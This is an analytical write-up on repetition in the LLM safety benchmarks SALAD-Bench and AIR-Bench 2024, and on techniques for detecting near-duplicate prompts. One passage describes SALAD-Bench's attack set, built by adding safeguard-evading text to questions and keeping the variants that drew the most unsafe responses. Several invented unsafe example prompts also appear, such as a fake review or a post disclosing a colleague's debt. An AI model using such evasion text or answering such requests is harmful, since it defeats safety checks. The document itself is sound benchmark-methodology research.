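Both steps may have made the leaves less varied, although nobody has measured this. For example, a question might involve a landlord who wants bad reviews posted about a tenant's café so that the tenant gives up the lease. One model might file this under fake reviews, another under defamation and a third under manipulation. Without an agreed category, the question would presumably be dropped, while "Write a fake five-star review of a café" would pass easily. The harm filter has a similar bias, because a request with an obvious purpose is likely to score higher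 than one whose harm takes some thought to recognise. Applying both filters keeps the typical questions, which are also those a generator repeats most.

Finally, four members of the team checked a random sample of 458 questions. They judged 96.7% to be unsafe and 94.3% to be in the right category. At those rates, the whole base set would contain about 700 questions that are not unsafe and about 1,200 in the wrong category.

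The four checkers recorded whether each question was unsafe and whether its category was right, but not whether two questions made the same request. Recording this too would have taken little extra work and, across all the leaves, would have given a rough estimate of how repetitive the benchmark is. The sample contained about seven questions per leaf, which form 21 pairs. In a leaf with 50 equally common scenarios, about 36% of such samples would contain at least one repeated scenario. With only 10 scenarios, about 94% would.

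### Leaves of 86 and 964 questions

Li and colleagues list between 86 and 964 questions for each category in the base set. At least ten categories have fewer than 200, which contradicts their description of the set as having at least 200 in every category. The table gives some examples.

| Leaf | Questions |
|---|---|
| Theft | 964 |
| Violent crimes | 759 |
| Fake review generation | 292 |
| Campaign materials | 189 |
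| Government secrets | 140 |
| Labour issues | 114 |
| Trade affairs | 86 |

The average leaf category has 323 questions. Some have 184 or 195, slightly below the stated minimum of 200, which makes no practical difference. But trade affairs has less than half the minimum, and theft has 11 times as many questions as trade affairs.

Several parts of the process could have caused this. The harm filter may have removed more questions about trade or campaign materials because they sound less dangerous than questions about theft. The vote may have moved questions from one leaf to another. Or the generator may have repeated itself in the small leaves, so that the duplicate filter removed most of its output. Only the last explanation would make a low count a sign of repetition. Readers can't tell which explanation applies without a count of removals at each step.

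A high count is not a sign of variety. The 964 theft questions could cover many more scenarios than the 86 on trade affairs, or they could be many more versions of a few common ones. The larger leaves do have more influence on the overall score, because the team counts every question equally. Theft makes up 4.5% of the base set and trade affairs 0.4%.

The safest models have such high overall scores that their results can differ little between leaf categories. Claude 2 gave safe responses to 99.77% of the base questions, which means about 49 unsafe responses across 66 leaf categories. Its weakest category could be the one where a single request that it answers unsafely happened to appear five times.

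### More items from the same questions

Li and colleagues give SALAD-Bench's total size as 30,000, of which the base set accounts for about 21,000. The remaining 9,000 or so are multiple-choice items and altered questions, all built from base questions, so they add no new underlying requests.

The multiple-choice set has about 4,000 items in pairs that share a base question, so it uses about 2,000 base questions, or 30 per leaf. For each base question, the team used GPT-4 to write safe answers and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write unsafe ones, then picked three answers from the mixture. The model must choose the safe answers in one item of each pair and the unsafe answers in the other.

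The two items in a pair are not near-duplicates, because they ask for opposite things, and models often treated them very differently. GPT-4 gave matching answers to 86.9% of the pairs, such as A and B for the safe choices and C for the unsafe one. GPT-3.5 did so for only 14.6%. Claude 2 declined 36% of the items that asked for safe answers and 88% of those that asked for unsafe ones. Some of the inconsistency arose because models failed to write their answers in the required format. The second item still adds information about how a model handles that question, but not about other questions, and one badly written answer option could spoil both items.

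To build a harder set, the team took about 4,000 base questions that models did not usually refuse and added text meant to get past a model's safeguards. This produced about 240,000 candidates, or 60 per base question. The team tested them all on its selected models and kept the 5,000 that drew the highest share of unsafe responses.

The 5,000 items were built from only about 4,000 base questions, so at least 1,000 of them must reuse a base question that another item already covers. The real number is probably much higher, because if most models respond unsafely to one version of a question, they are likely to do so for many of its other versions, and the team describes no limit on how many versions could be kept. A few hundred base questions could in principle supply the whole set. Gemini's safety rate fell from 88.3% on the base set to 20.0% on this one, but a reader can't tell how many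 different requests account for the drop.

A smaller set for testing attacks avoids this problem. It contains 200 base questions that were hard to attack, each with one added defensive text.

### AIR-Bench 2024: six requests and eighteen prompts

The taxonomy behind AIR-Bench 2024, presented in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), draws on eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and on 16 company policies. It has four levels, from four broad areas at the top to 314 specific categories at the bottom. Zeng and colleagues wanted a benchmark that followed these policies closely, because earlier ones had based their categories on previous literature or intuition. By their comparison, one of the most extensive benchmarks of 2024 addressed only 71% of the 314 categories.

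AIR-Bench has 5 to 10 base prompts in each fine risk category, plus two variants of each prompt. One variant puts the request into dialect, and the other adds an appeal to authority. Each category therefore has 15 to 30 prompts, and the benchmark has 5,694 in all.

With three prompts for each request, the number of base prompts follows directly:

5,694 ÷ 3 = 1,898 base prompts

1,898 ÷ 314 ≈ 6.0 base prompts per leaf

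The average is close to the bottom of the range from 5 to 10. The minimum of 5 for each of the 314 leaves accounts for 1,570 base prompts, and the other 328 are spread over the leaves. A leaf with 10 prompts has five of these extras, so at most 65 leaves can have 10, and most have 5, 6 or 7.

Dividing by three works only if every base prompt has exactly two variants. A Stanford data bank of models' results on Zeng and colleagues' benchmark lists 7,723 items, 2,029 more than the paper's total, and doesn't explain the difference. Because 7,723 is not a multiple of three, the items can't all belong to complete sets of one base prompt and two variants. The figure of 1,898 therefore describes the benchmark as published, and anyone using the imported version would need to recount the base prompts.

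Each leaf has so few base prompts that a single one can have a large effect on its score. If a model switches between refusing and complying on all three forms of one request, the refusal rate of an average leaf changes by 3 prompts out of 18, or about 17 percentage points.

### Leaves that combine two lists

Some of AIR-Bench 2024's fine categories come from crossing one list with another. Each fine category under discrimination pairs an activity, such as unfair treatment at work, with a protected characteristic, such as age or religion. Each one under privacy pairs an act, such as disclosing data without permission, with a type of data, such as health or financial records.

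The invented prompts below show how this could look in the privacy branch.

| | Health records | Financial records |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing without permission | Write a post telling my team why Sam was off sick. | Write a post telling my team how much debt Sam has. |
| Collecting without permission | Draft a friendly survey that gets staff to reveal their illnesses. | Draft a friendly survey that gets staff to reveal their debts. |

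This layout makes sense because laws and company policies list these characteristics and data types separately, and a hospital may need to know how a model handles health records in particular. A model can also respond differently depending on the characteristic or data type, for example by protecting medical details more carefully than financial ones.

Some of the 314 leaves in AIR-Bench 2024 cover related subjects. A generator could reuse the same scenarios across a row and change only the type of data, as in the earlier example of unfair hiring. How often this happened depends on how well the builders varied the contexts from leaf to leaf.

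### Two duplicates in a sample

In the AIR-Bench paper, Zeng and colleagues report dropping two duplicates during a human check of a sample from the benchmark, but they do not state what caused them. Whether two is a negligible number depends on the cause and on the size and design of the sample.

The two could have been repeats in the benchmark. A random sample rarely includes both members of a duplicate pair, so finding even two pairs suggests that many more exist. In a sample of 500 prompts out of 5,694, for example, the chance of drawing both members of a given pair is about 0.8%, so two pairs in the sample would suggest roughly 260 in the whole benchmark.

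The duplicates could also have come from the sampling. If the software could draw the same prompt more than once, a sample of 150 would contain about two repeats by chance, even if the benchmark had no duplicates. Or the checkers may have counted a base prompt and its variant as duplicates. Every base prompt has two variants in the collection, so a random sample of a little over 100 prompts would contain about two such pairs.

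These sample sizes are only examples, and sampling category by category would give different numbers. The check is consistent with a benchmark having hardly any accidental duplicates or hundreds of them.

### Planned and accidental repetition

AIR-Bench 2024's approach is defensible. Its instructions called for varied contexts, people reviewed the prompts, and the two rewordings were meant to test whether a model still refuses a request when it is worded differently. If a model refuses a request in standard English but grants it in dialect, that weakness would not show up with the base prompts alone.

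This kind of repetition is planned. The builder knows which prompts belong together and can record it, so a reader can treat the three versions of a request as one prompt cluster, a group of related prompts. Dividing the number of prompts by three gives the number of requests the benchmark covers. Accidental repetition occurs when a generator writes the same request twice and the builder doesn't notice. No label links the two prompts, so they count as separate evidence until someone finds the match.

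Planned repetition is still a problem if the scoring doesn't account for it. The invented results below compare two models on one leaf category with six base prompts.

| Refusals | Base prompts | Dialect | Appeal to authority | Leaf total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 15 of 18 |
| Model B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 15 of 18 |

Both models have a refusal rate of 83%, but their developers would need to fix different things. Model A has a gap in what it refuses, because it grants one request however the user words it. Model B has no such gap, but it grants half the requests when the user appeals to authority. The variants were meant to reveal this kind of difference, and the single total hides it. Reporting a separate rate for each column would show it without further testing, and would make clear that each rate is based on six requests.

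SALAD-Bench is also more exposed to accidental repetition, because its average leaf has 323 base questions, about 53 times as many as an average AIR-Bench leaf. Take the earlier example of a leaf with 50 possible scenarios, 5 of which carry 80% of the probability. From that leaf, 323 independently generated questions would cover about 39 scenarios, with an average of 8 questions on each. Six base prompts, about the AIR-Bench average, would cover between 4 and 5 scenarios, so most of them would be distinct.

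On these assumptions, the SALAD-Bench leaf covers far more of its subject than the AIR-Bench leaf but contains much more repetition. The AIR-Bench leaf misses nine-tenths of the scenarios, and it has little accidental repetition before the builders add variants because it contains so few base prompts. The example leaves out SALAD-Bench's duplicate filter and AIR-Bench's instructions for varied contexts, both of which should reduce the repetition. It does suggest that readers should distrust the prompt counts of SALAD-Bench and AIR-Bench leaves for different reasons. An unknown number of the 323 questions in the SALAD-Bench leaf repeat the same request, while the 18 prompts in the AIR-Bench leaf contain at most six distinct requests.

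### Later versions and recent scores

As far as the published record shows, neither benchmark has changed its categories much since 2024. Li and colleagues posted the fourth version of the SALAD-Bench paper in June 2024, and *Findings of the ACL*, a computational linguistics publication, accepted it that year. The version of AIR-Bench that Zeng and colleagues presented at the 2025 ICLR conference still has 314 categories and 5,694 prompts.

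Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs a public leaderboard for AIR-Bench 2024. A file index for the leaderboard's July 2024 release lists score tables for every level of the taxonomy, down to the individual leaves (Stanford NLP, 2024), so a reader can look up how a model did on a leaf with about 18 prompts. A later index shows that the February 2025 release still used the 2024 benchmark (Stanford NLP, 2025).

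The Stanford data bank now covers 66 models, up from the 22 that Zeng and colleagues first tested. It lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that top models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them well. It also includes each model's score on each item. With labels for the base prompts, a reader could use those scores to calculate separate rates for base prompts, dialect variants and appeals to authority.

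Other reports give less detail. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *AIR-Bench* leaderboard had only one result, an overall score of 0.880 that Microsoft had reported for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. If that is the refusal rate on all 5,694 prompts, the model did not clearly refuse about 680 of them. The same score could come from 680 separate requests that each got through in one form, or from about 230 requests that got through in all three.

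In 2026, Yu and colleagues used AIR-Bench results to estimate how often a model might fail in real use. For each of four broad categories, they multiplied the share of prompts that Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse by the share of conversations on that subject in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts, and 0.05% of the conversations were about self-harm, which gives about 1 failure in 100,000 queries.

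Two of their four results don't match the formula. For violence and extremism, a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79% give about 1.5 failures per 1,000 queries, but the published table lists 11.5. For sexual content, 84.8% and 5.93% give about 9, but the table lists 1.2. After correction, sexual content replaces violence and extremism as the most frequent of the four failures. Their main point still holds, because the corrected frequencies differ by a factor of several hundred.

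Weighting by real use corrects for the arbitrary number of prompts in each broad category of a benchmark, but not for the number of prompts per request within a category.

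## How near-duplicate prompts are detected

Counting the distinct requests in a leaf category requires deciding which of its prompts make the same request. Software can do most of this work. It cleans up the text, deletes exact copies, scores the remaining pairs for similarity, links the pairs that score above a cutoff, and treats each linked group as one prompt cluster. A person then checks a sample of the results. Most errors come from the scoring, because programs measure shared wording or related meaning, and two prompts can be similar in both without making the same request.

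These five invented prompts show where each method goes wrong.

| | Prompt | Request |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a five-star review of a café I have never visited. | Fake praise |
| B | Write a 5-star review for a café I've never visited. | Fake praise |
| C | Knock us up a five-star write-up for some caff I've never set foot in, mate. | Fake praise |
| D | Write a one-star review of a café I have never visited. | Fake criticism |
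| E | Write a message asking my staff to review our café as if they were customers. | Staff posing as customers |

A careful reader would probably count three distinct requests. Under the broad "core concept" rule in BELLS-O, D might count as the same request as the first three prompts, leaving two distinct requests.

### Tidying the text

Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces. The check in *FUSE*, for example, puts every prompt in lower case and strips out the spaces. Prompts that are identical after this step are exact copies, and a program can find them by sorting the list, without comparing every pair.

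None of the five prompts is an exact copy of another, but normalisation still affects the later steps. If a program treats "5" and "five" as different words, and does the same with "I've" and "I have", A and B share 7 of the 14 distinct words between them. If it first converts each pair to a single form, they share 10 of 12. Some builders also delete very common words, which is riskier because many lists of such words include "not", and removing it can reverse what a prompt asks for.

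### Comparing words and characters

The usual measure of shared wording is Jaccard similarity. If X and Y are the sets of words in two prompts, it is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

For A and B this is 10/12, or 0.83. Comparing single words ignores their order, so many programs compare short overlapping sequences instead, such as "write a five", "a five star" and "five star review". FUSE uses sequences of eight characters. The scores below use the five prompts after normalisation, with hyphens turned into spaces.

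| Compared with A | Same request? | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| C | Yes | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| D | No | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| E | No | 0.18 | 0.00 |

B and D get the same scores because each differs from A by one word. The formula weights the change from "of" to "for" the same as the change from "five" to "one". The dialect prompt, C, scores far below D even though it makes the same request as A. No cutoff on either measure would group A with B and C but leave out D.

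These methods also miss rewordings in real data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* tested standard filters on pairs of programming tasks that it had already confirmed as duplicates in meaning. A filter that combined a Jaccard cutoff of 0.8 with a search for shared 13-word sequences removed 0.09% of the pairs for one benchmark and none for the other. The best single filter removed 6.5%. The test was hard because the developers of the training data had already removed text that shared long passages with the benchmarks. Still, a builder who has run only a word-based filter has little reason to think the reworded prompts are gone.

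Word overlap is better than embeddings at finding texts with a common origin. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) compared pairs of news reports about the same event, some derived from the same source and some written independently. When a derived pair was compared with an independent pair, five-word Jaccard similarity scored the derived pair higher 90% of the time. Embeddings and cross-encoders (models that read both texts together) did so 61–76% of the time. But independent reports of one event do mean nearly the same thing, so embeddings correctly scored them as similar. For a benchmark, the result suggests using word overlap to find prompts made from one template, and a measure of meaning to find similar requests that two people wrote independently.

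A measure called TF-IDF gives rare words more weight than common ones. That should help in a leaf on fake reviews, where nearly every prompt contains "review", so sharing that word is weak evidence that two prompts match. In the news test, TF-IDF scored 80%, between Jaccard and the embeddings.

### Comparing meanings

Embeddings can match prompts that share few words. Sentence-BERT, introduced by Reimers and Gurevych in 2019, is a common way to make them. It runs each text through a language model that produces a list of numbers for every token, then averages these lists into one embedding. Training on pairs of sentences with known relationships teaches the model to give related sentences similar embeddings. Because it reads each text separately, 20 prompts need 20 runs of the model, while a cross-encoder would need one for each of the 190 pairs. A popular small model of this type, all-MiniLM-L6-v2,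 turns each text into 384 numbers, according to *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σᵢ uᵢ² × √Σᵢ vᵢ²)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions matter. If each text had only two numbers, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) would give (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

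An embedding model may well score C close to A, since "never set foot in" and "never visited" mean the same. It will probably score D even closer to A, because they share 11 of their 12 words and the one that differs has limited influence on the average.

Near-duplicates are also harder to distinguish when the topic is narrow. All the prompts in a leaf on fake reviews are about reviews, so even unrelated scenarios have high similarity scores, an effect that Schaeffer and colleagues found in ordinary writing. A cutoff that works across a varied collection may therefore merge most of the prompts in a narrow leaf.

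In *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of removing near-duplicate prompts: embeddings and SimHash, a short code that summarises a text. Their dataset covers 112 domains of safety, values and culture, and a language model wrote extra prompts for domains that had few. The embedding method discarded 14.7% of the prompts, against 6.8% for SimHash. By their count, it wrongly removed distinct prompts far more often (14.8% against 5.6%), and losses in rare domains were also higher (11.6% against 3.9%). Although it discarded more prompts, it also left more near-duplicates behind (4.6% against 2.1%). They don't explain how they identified either kind of error, and they give no cutoff for the embeddings, so a better-chosen cutoff might have narrowed the gap.

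### From similar pairs to clusters

Once every pair has a score, a program can build a similarity graph, in which each prompt is a point and a link joins each pair that scores at or above the cutoff. In the simplest method, all prompts connected by a path of links form one cluster, and the number of clusters is the estimated number of distinct requests. The cosine similarities below are invented.

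| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1 |

| Method | Clusters | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.95 | A+B, C, D, E | 4 |
| Cutoff of 0.80 | A+B+C+D, E | 2 |
| Careful reader | A+B+C, D, E | 3 |

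Lowering the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.80 halves the count. A cutoff of 0.88 gives the reader's total of three, but only by chance, because it puts D with A and B and leaves C on its own. A count can therefore look right when the clusters are wrong, so someone checking the software has to read the clusters too.

At a cutoff of 0.80, C and D end up in the same cluster because both link to A and B, even though their similarity to each other is only 0.78. In a larger set, such chains can be much longer. A request for fake praise of a café might link to a request for fake praise of a hotel, then to one for a hotel brochure, then to one for an ordinary travel article. Each link looks reasonable, but the first and last prompts have almost nothing in common.

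A stricter rule, complete linkage, merges two groups only if every pair across them passes the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.80, it would stop the chain by keeping C out of the cluster with D. But it would also separate C from A and B, because D has already joined them. A different clustering rule can't fix this, because the scores put the wrong pairs closest together.

### Choosing a cutoff

The most reliable way to choose a cutoff is to have people label some pairs of prompts as near-duplicates or not. Most random pairs obviously differ, so it is better to take some from each band of similarity. Two people should label the pairs separately, without seeing the scores. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* used this method for news reports, with its first two authors doing the labeling. Each possible cutoff can then be judged by how many of the labeled pairs it classifies correctly.

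*Physics-R1* (2026) searched for overlap between a large set of physics training problems and several benchmarks, and found 4,846 pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the pairs into close duplicates and problems that only shared a topic. The table totals the results for four similarity cutoffs. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and recall is the share of known duplicates that the cutoff flags.

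| Cutoff | Pairs flagged | Duplicates among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 | 17 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 144 | 27 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.87 | 1,303 | 81 | 6% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 4,846 | 134 | 3% | 100% |

The 100% recall in the last row was measured only on pairs above 0.85, and there were probably more duplicates below it. No cutoff works well, because a high one misses most of the duplicates and a low one mixes them with thousands of other problems on the same topic. A model, rather than a person, assigned the labels, and it counted a problem with changed numbers as a duplicate.

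These figures differ sharply from those in *Soft Contamination*, where most pairs above 0.8 were real duplicates. The two studies used different embedding models, texts and definitions, so both results may be right. But a cutoff of 0.85 taken from one setting could give very misleading results in the other.

Borrowing a cutoff does less harm in some tasks. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested 13 tasks that involve matching records, such as finding the same voter after a change of address. Using one cutoff for all the tasks, instead of fitting one to each, lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.6 points and at most 5.2. Finding the one record that matches is probably easier than judging dozens of similar prompts.

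If nobody has time to label pairs, a comparison dataset can show how much similarity to expect from the topic alone. For 200 generated prompts about fake reviews, a good comparison is 200 prompts on the same subject written by different people. Suppose 40% of the generated prompts have a neighbour with similarity above 0.85, but only 5% of the human-written ones do. The topic can't explain the difference, so the generator is a likely cause. Both sets need to be the same size because every added prompt is another chance for a close match.

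In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), story-writing prompts had an average similarity of 0.668 to their closest different prompt, measured with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A score of 0.85 is therefore unusually high for story prompts, which can be about anything, but it would be less remarkable within a narrow risk category. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* accounted for shared subject matter by comparing each instruction with one for a different task in the same field, such as medicine.

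*Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) sets its cutoffs as percentiles of the distances between 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, because the six embedding models it tested produced very different ranges of scores. Percentiles make the models comparable, but they can't show whether a set contains any duplicates. A rule that links the closest 5% of pairs will link about 10 of the 190 pairs in a leaf of 20, even if all 20 prompts are distinct. Anyone reusing such a method also needs to check whether it measures similarity or distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so close pairs have low distances, but the paper describes linking pairs whose distance is *above* the cutoff.

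Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, also avoid picking a single cutoff by treating the number of clusters as unknown. Their method tries many numbers, starting from a loose expectation of about half as many clusters as prompts. For each number, it groups the prompts by cosine similarity and calculates how well the groups explain a model's results, assuming all prompts in a group have the same chance of success. Groupings that explain the results better get more weight in the final estimate.

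The resulting clusters largely agreed with human judgments on four sets of adversarial prompts. On one set, the automatic clusters predicted the results slightly better than the human labels did. The method needs a model's responses, and its clusters partly reflect that model's behaviour, so using them to test whether similar prompts draw similar responses would be circular.

For most benchmarks, the simplest safeguard is to report the number of clusters at several cutoffs. *FUSE* gives results for Jaccard similarities of 0.50 and 0.80. If a fine category of 20 prompts has between 14 and 16 clusters over a wide range of cutoffs, the choice of cutoff hardly matters. If the count falls from 18 to 4, readers need labelled pairs before they can trust any one count.

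### Asking a language model

A language model can compare two prompts directly and classify whether they make the same request. This should help with prompts like A and D, where a single word changes the purpose. Recent tests partly support this, but they don't show that language models are better at every kind of matching.

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten language models with 26 embedding models. On a set of duplicate questions, three of the stronger language models scored 82 to 85 for average precision, a measure of how well duplicates rank above other pairs, while the best embedding models scored over 99. The test favoured the embedding models because the language models could answer only yes or no, which ranks pairs very coarsely. On a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, the same three language models scored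 93 to 97 and the best embedding model about 86. That task is closer to spotting that "one-star" has replaced "five-star" in a prompt, because small words can reverse the answer.

The methods can also make different mistakes even when they are equally accurate overall. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) tested 2,194 pairs of product listings. A Jaccard rule and a language model were each correct on about 95% of them, but there were 67 pairs that only the rule got right and 64 that only the model did. In these cases, the model tended to be correct when listings for the same product shared few words, and the rule was correct when they shared an exact product code but had different descriptions. More detailed instructions with examples reduced the model's recall from 90% to 85%, so a builder should test any new instruction on labelled pairs.

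*Soft Contamination* checked its language model judge against 190 pairs that people had labelled. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs with equivalent tasks and wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. It was weaker on partial matches, missing 30% of the competition problem pairs in which one task covered only part of the other.

At an error rate of 5.5%, a judge that compares every pair in a leaf of 20 distinct prompts would produce about 10 false matches among the 190 pairs, and chains of those matches could merge much of the leaf. The real number might be lower, because the judge in that study saw only pairs that were already quite similar. Judging each pair twice, once in each order, and accepting only consistent answers would probably help too.

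Cost is another reason to limit the number of pairs a language model checks. One pass through El Assadi and colleagues' 37 tasks cost $154 with the best language model and $0.11 with an embedding model of similar overall quality. *Physics-R1* therefore first collected every training problem with a five-word Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4 or a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, then used a language model to check only those.

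The first stage has to pass many candidate pairs to the judge, because any duplicates it filters out will be missed. In *Soft Contamination*, only 28% of the competition problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 76% had one among their 100 closest. A small risk category doesn't need this stage, because the judge can check every pair.

Finally, a person reads some of the results. The least similar pair in each large cluster is a good place to look for chains, and pairs just below the cutoff show what the software missed. If someone checks 100 randomly chosen links and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all the links is probably below about 3%. That is reassuring for a small leaf, but a benchmark with thousands of links could still contain dozens of wrong ones.

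### Hashing for large sets

A set of n prompts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A leaf category of 20 prompts has 190, which a laptop can compare in a fraction of a second. AIR-Bench 2024 has about 16 million pairs, and SALAD-Bench's base set has 227 million. The pool of two million texts behind SafetyFlow has about two trillion, which makes comparing every pair impractical.

Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of the comparisons. It gives each text a short code, and similar texts are likely to get the same code, so a program needs to compare only texts whose codes match. Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* defines such a scheme as one where the probability that two items get the same code equals their similarity.

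MinHash picks one word, or word sequence, from each text so that the probability of two texts having the same pick equals their Jaccard similarity. For words, this similarity is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number that appear in either. MinHash puts all possible words in a random order and picks the one from each text that comes earliest. Every word that appears in either text is equally likely to come earliest, and the picks match only if the earliest word appears in both.

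One match is weak evidence, so programs repeat this with many random orders. A typical design might use 100 orders in 20 groups of five, and compare two texts only if all five results match in at least one group. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

The program has an over 99.9% chance of comparing A and B, which have a Jaccard similarity of 0.83, but only about an 8% chance of comparing A and the dialect prompt C, which have a similarity of 0.33.

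Random-hyperplane hashing works with embeddings. It draws a random flat surface through the origin and gives each embedding a 1 or a 0 depending on which side it falls. Two embeddings get different bits only if the surface passes between them. If the angle between them is θ, in radians, the chance of that is θ/π, so

P(same bit) = 1 − θ/π

A cosine similarity of 0.97 means an angle of about 14 degrees and a 92% chance of sharing a bit, while 0.62 means about 52 degrees and a 71% chance. With the invented similarities and 64 random surfaces, A and B would differ on about 5 bits, A and D on about 9, and A and C on about 12. Each count could easily be two or three bits higher or lower by chance. Short codes are good for finding candidates but too rough for the final decision, and longer codes reduce the noise.

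Hashing doesn't help within a leaf category of 20 prompts, because comparing every pair is instant and the hash codes can only add errors. Even for SALAD-Bench's base set, whose builders used hashing, a modern computer could calculate all 227 million cosine similarities from 384-number embeddings within minutes. Hashing becomes necessary for pools of millions of texts, such as the raw material for a new benchmark.

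### One leaf, neighbouring leaves or the whole benchmark

Searching for near-duplicates within a leaf shows how many distinct requests its score is based on. If the leaf is small, people can compare every pair of prompts themselves. An average AIR-Bench leaf has about six base prompts, which form 15 pairs, so the 314 leaves contain roughly 5,000 pairs. At 20 seconds a pair, one person could read them all in about 28 hours. This would establish how many accidental duplicates there are within leaves, which the builders' sample could not.

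Searching across sibling leaf categories finds scenarios that a generator reused with a different group or type of data. One way to detect them is to replace the word that changes with a blank before comparing prompts. "Write a café job advert that puts off older applicants" and the same sentence about disabled applicants then become identical. A benchmark builder can record that the prompts share a scenario and still keep both.

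A search of the whole benchmark can also find the same request under different category names, such as financial fraud and financial crimes in SALAD-Bench. But it compares many more pairs, so it produces more false matches. If one in 10,000 pairs of distinct prompts passes the cutoff by mistake, a leaf of 20 prompts will usually have no false matches, while SALAD-Bench's base set of 21,318 will have about 22,700. If those matches were spread at random, they would link more than four-fifths of the base set into a single cluster. Real false matches would concentrate among prompts on similar topics, so they would be more likely to merge whole leaves. A benchmark-wide search therefore needs a stricter cutoff than a search within one leaf, or a second check on every match.

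Builders who reuse material can also compare separate prompt sets. *FUSE* compared its 298 multi-turn scenarios with its 200 single questions and found no pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 or more. Because the method compares sequences of characters, this result is good evidence that the builders did not copy text from one set to the other, but it can't rule out that both sets contain the same request in different words.

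## How much duplication has been measured

No published study appears to have counted the near-duplicates within the leaf categories of SALAD-Bench or AIR-Bench 2024. SafetyFlow reports the closest figures, with redundancy of around 30% in several safety benchmarks and 40% in AIR-Bench. These rates come from comparing prompts across datasets, so they don't show how often the prompts in one leaf repeat each other. Other researchers have counted duplicates in smaller sets of safety prompts and in tests on other subjects. Their results range from 7% to 87%, partly because they counted different things.

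### SafetyFlow's rates for five benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues use the 30% and 40% figures to argue that existing safety benchmarks are too repetitive. They filtered out similar prompts across datasets for four benchmarks, including AIR-Bench. Later in the paper, they compare five benchmarks: S-Eval, SafetyBench, SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench and their own SafetyFlowBench. The percentages probably describe the first four of these, which would put SALAD-Bench at around 30%.

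The five-way comparison counts a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to some text in SafetyFlow's raw data pool is above 0.75, measured with embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The pool of two million texts already contained material from SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench, S-Eval and several other datasets, so the team left identical texts out of the count to keep prompts from matching themselves.

Existing datasets supplied 47.6% of the pool, language models 30.9% and websites 21.5%. An AIR-Bench prompt asking for a fake café review could therefore match its own dialect variant, another base prompt in its leaf, a question from another benchmark or a Reddit post about a bad meal. Only a match with another base prompt in the same leaf would reveal accidental repetition within that leaf. Each prompt also has up to two million possible matches, far more than it would have among the 18 prompts of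 an average AIR-Bench leaf.

The 40% figure may also understate the repetition in AIR-Bench. Each base prompt has two variants, so the duplicate rate would be at least 67% if the pool held the whole benchmark and every variant had a similarity score above 0.75 with its base prompt. The lower figure means that the pool held only part of AIR-Bench or that many variants scored below the cutoff. Zhu's team describes the borrowed data as partial, but dialect could well lower the scores too.

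The paper reports a much lower duplicate rate for its own benchmark, but this rate is hard to interpret. Deduplication normally keeps one prompt from each group of similar ones. The discarded prompts would still be in the raw pool, so the kept prompt should still count as a duplicate when compared with that pool. The paper does not explain why the rate is lower.

### What SafetyFlow's deduplication removed

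SafetyFlow's deduplication agent uses the same embedding model and cutoff of 0.75. When the agent set the cutoff itself, it usually chose 0.9, which the team thought kept too many repeats. The agents also tended to recommend a second check for similar sentence structure, but the team dropped it because it would have taken too long on so much text.

Zhu and colleagues don't state how many texts this stage deleted, but they report how many prompts the finished benchmark contains when they switch off parts of the process.

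| Version of the process | Prompts without deduplication | Prompts with deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Full process | 46,534 | 23,446 |
| No rewording or translation | 37,386 | 21,368 |
| No newly generated prompts | 38,978 | 19,885 |

Deduplication halves the finished benchmark, and it affects reworded and translated prompts most. Rewording and translation add 9,148 prompts without deduplication and 2,078 with it, a drop of about three-quarters. Generating new prompts adds 7,556 without deduplication and 3,561 with it, a drop of about half. This fits the idea that rewording mostly produces near-duplicates, while generation produces a mixture of new requests and old ones.

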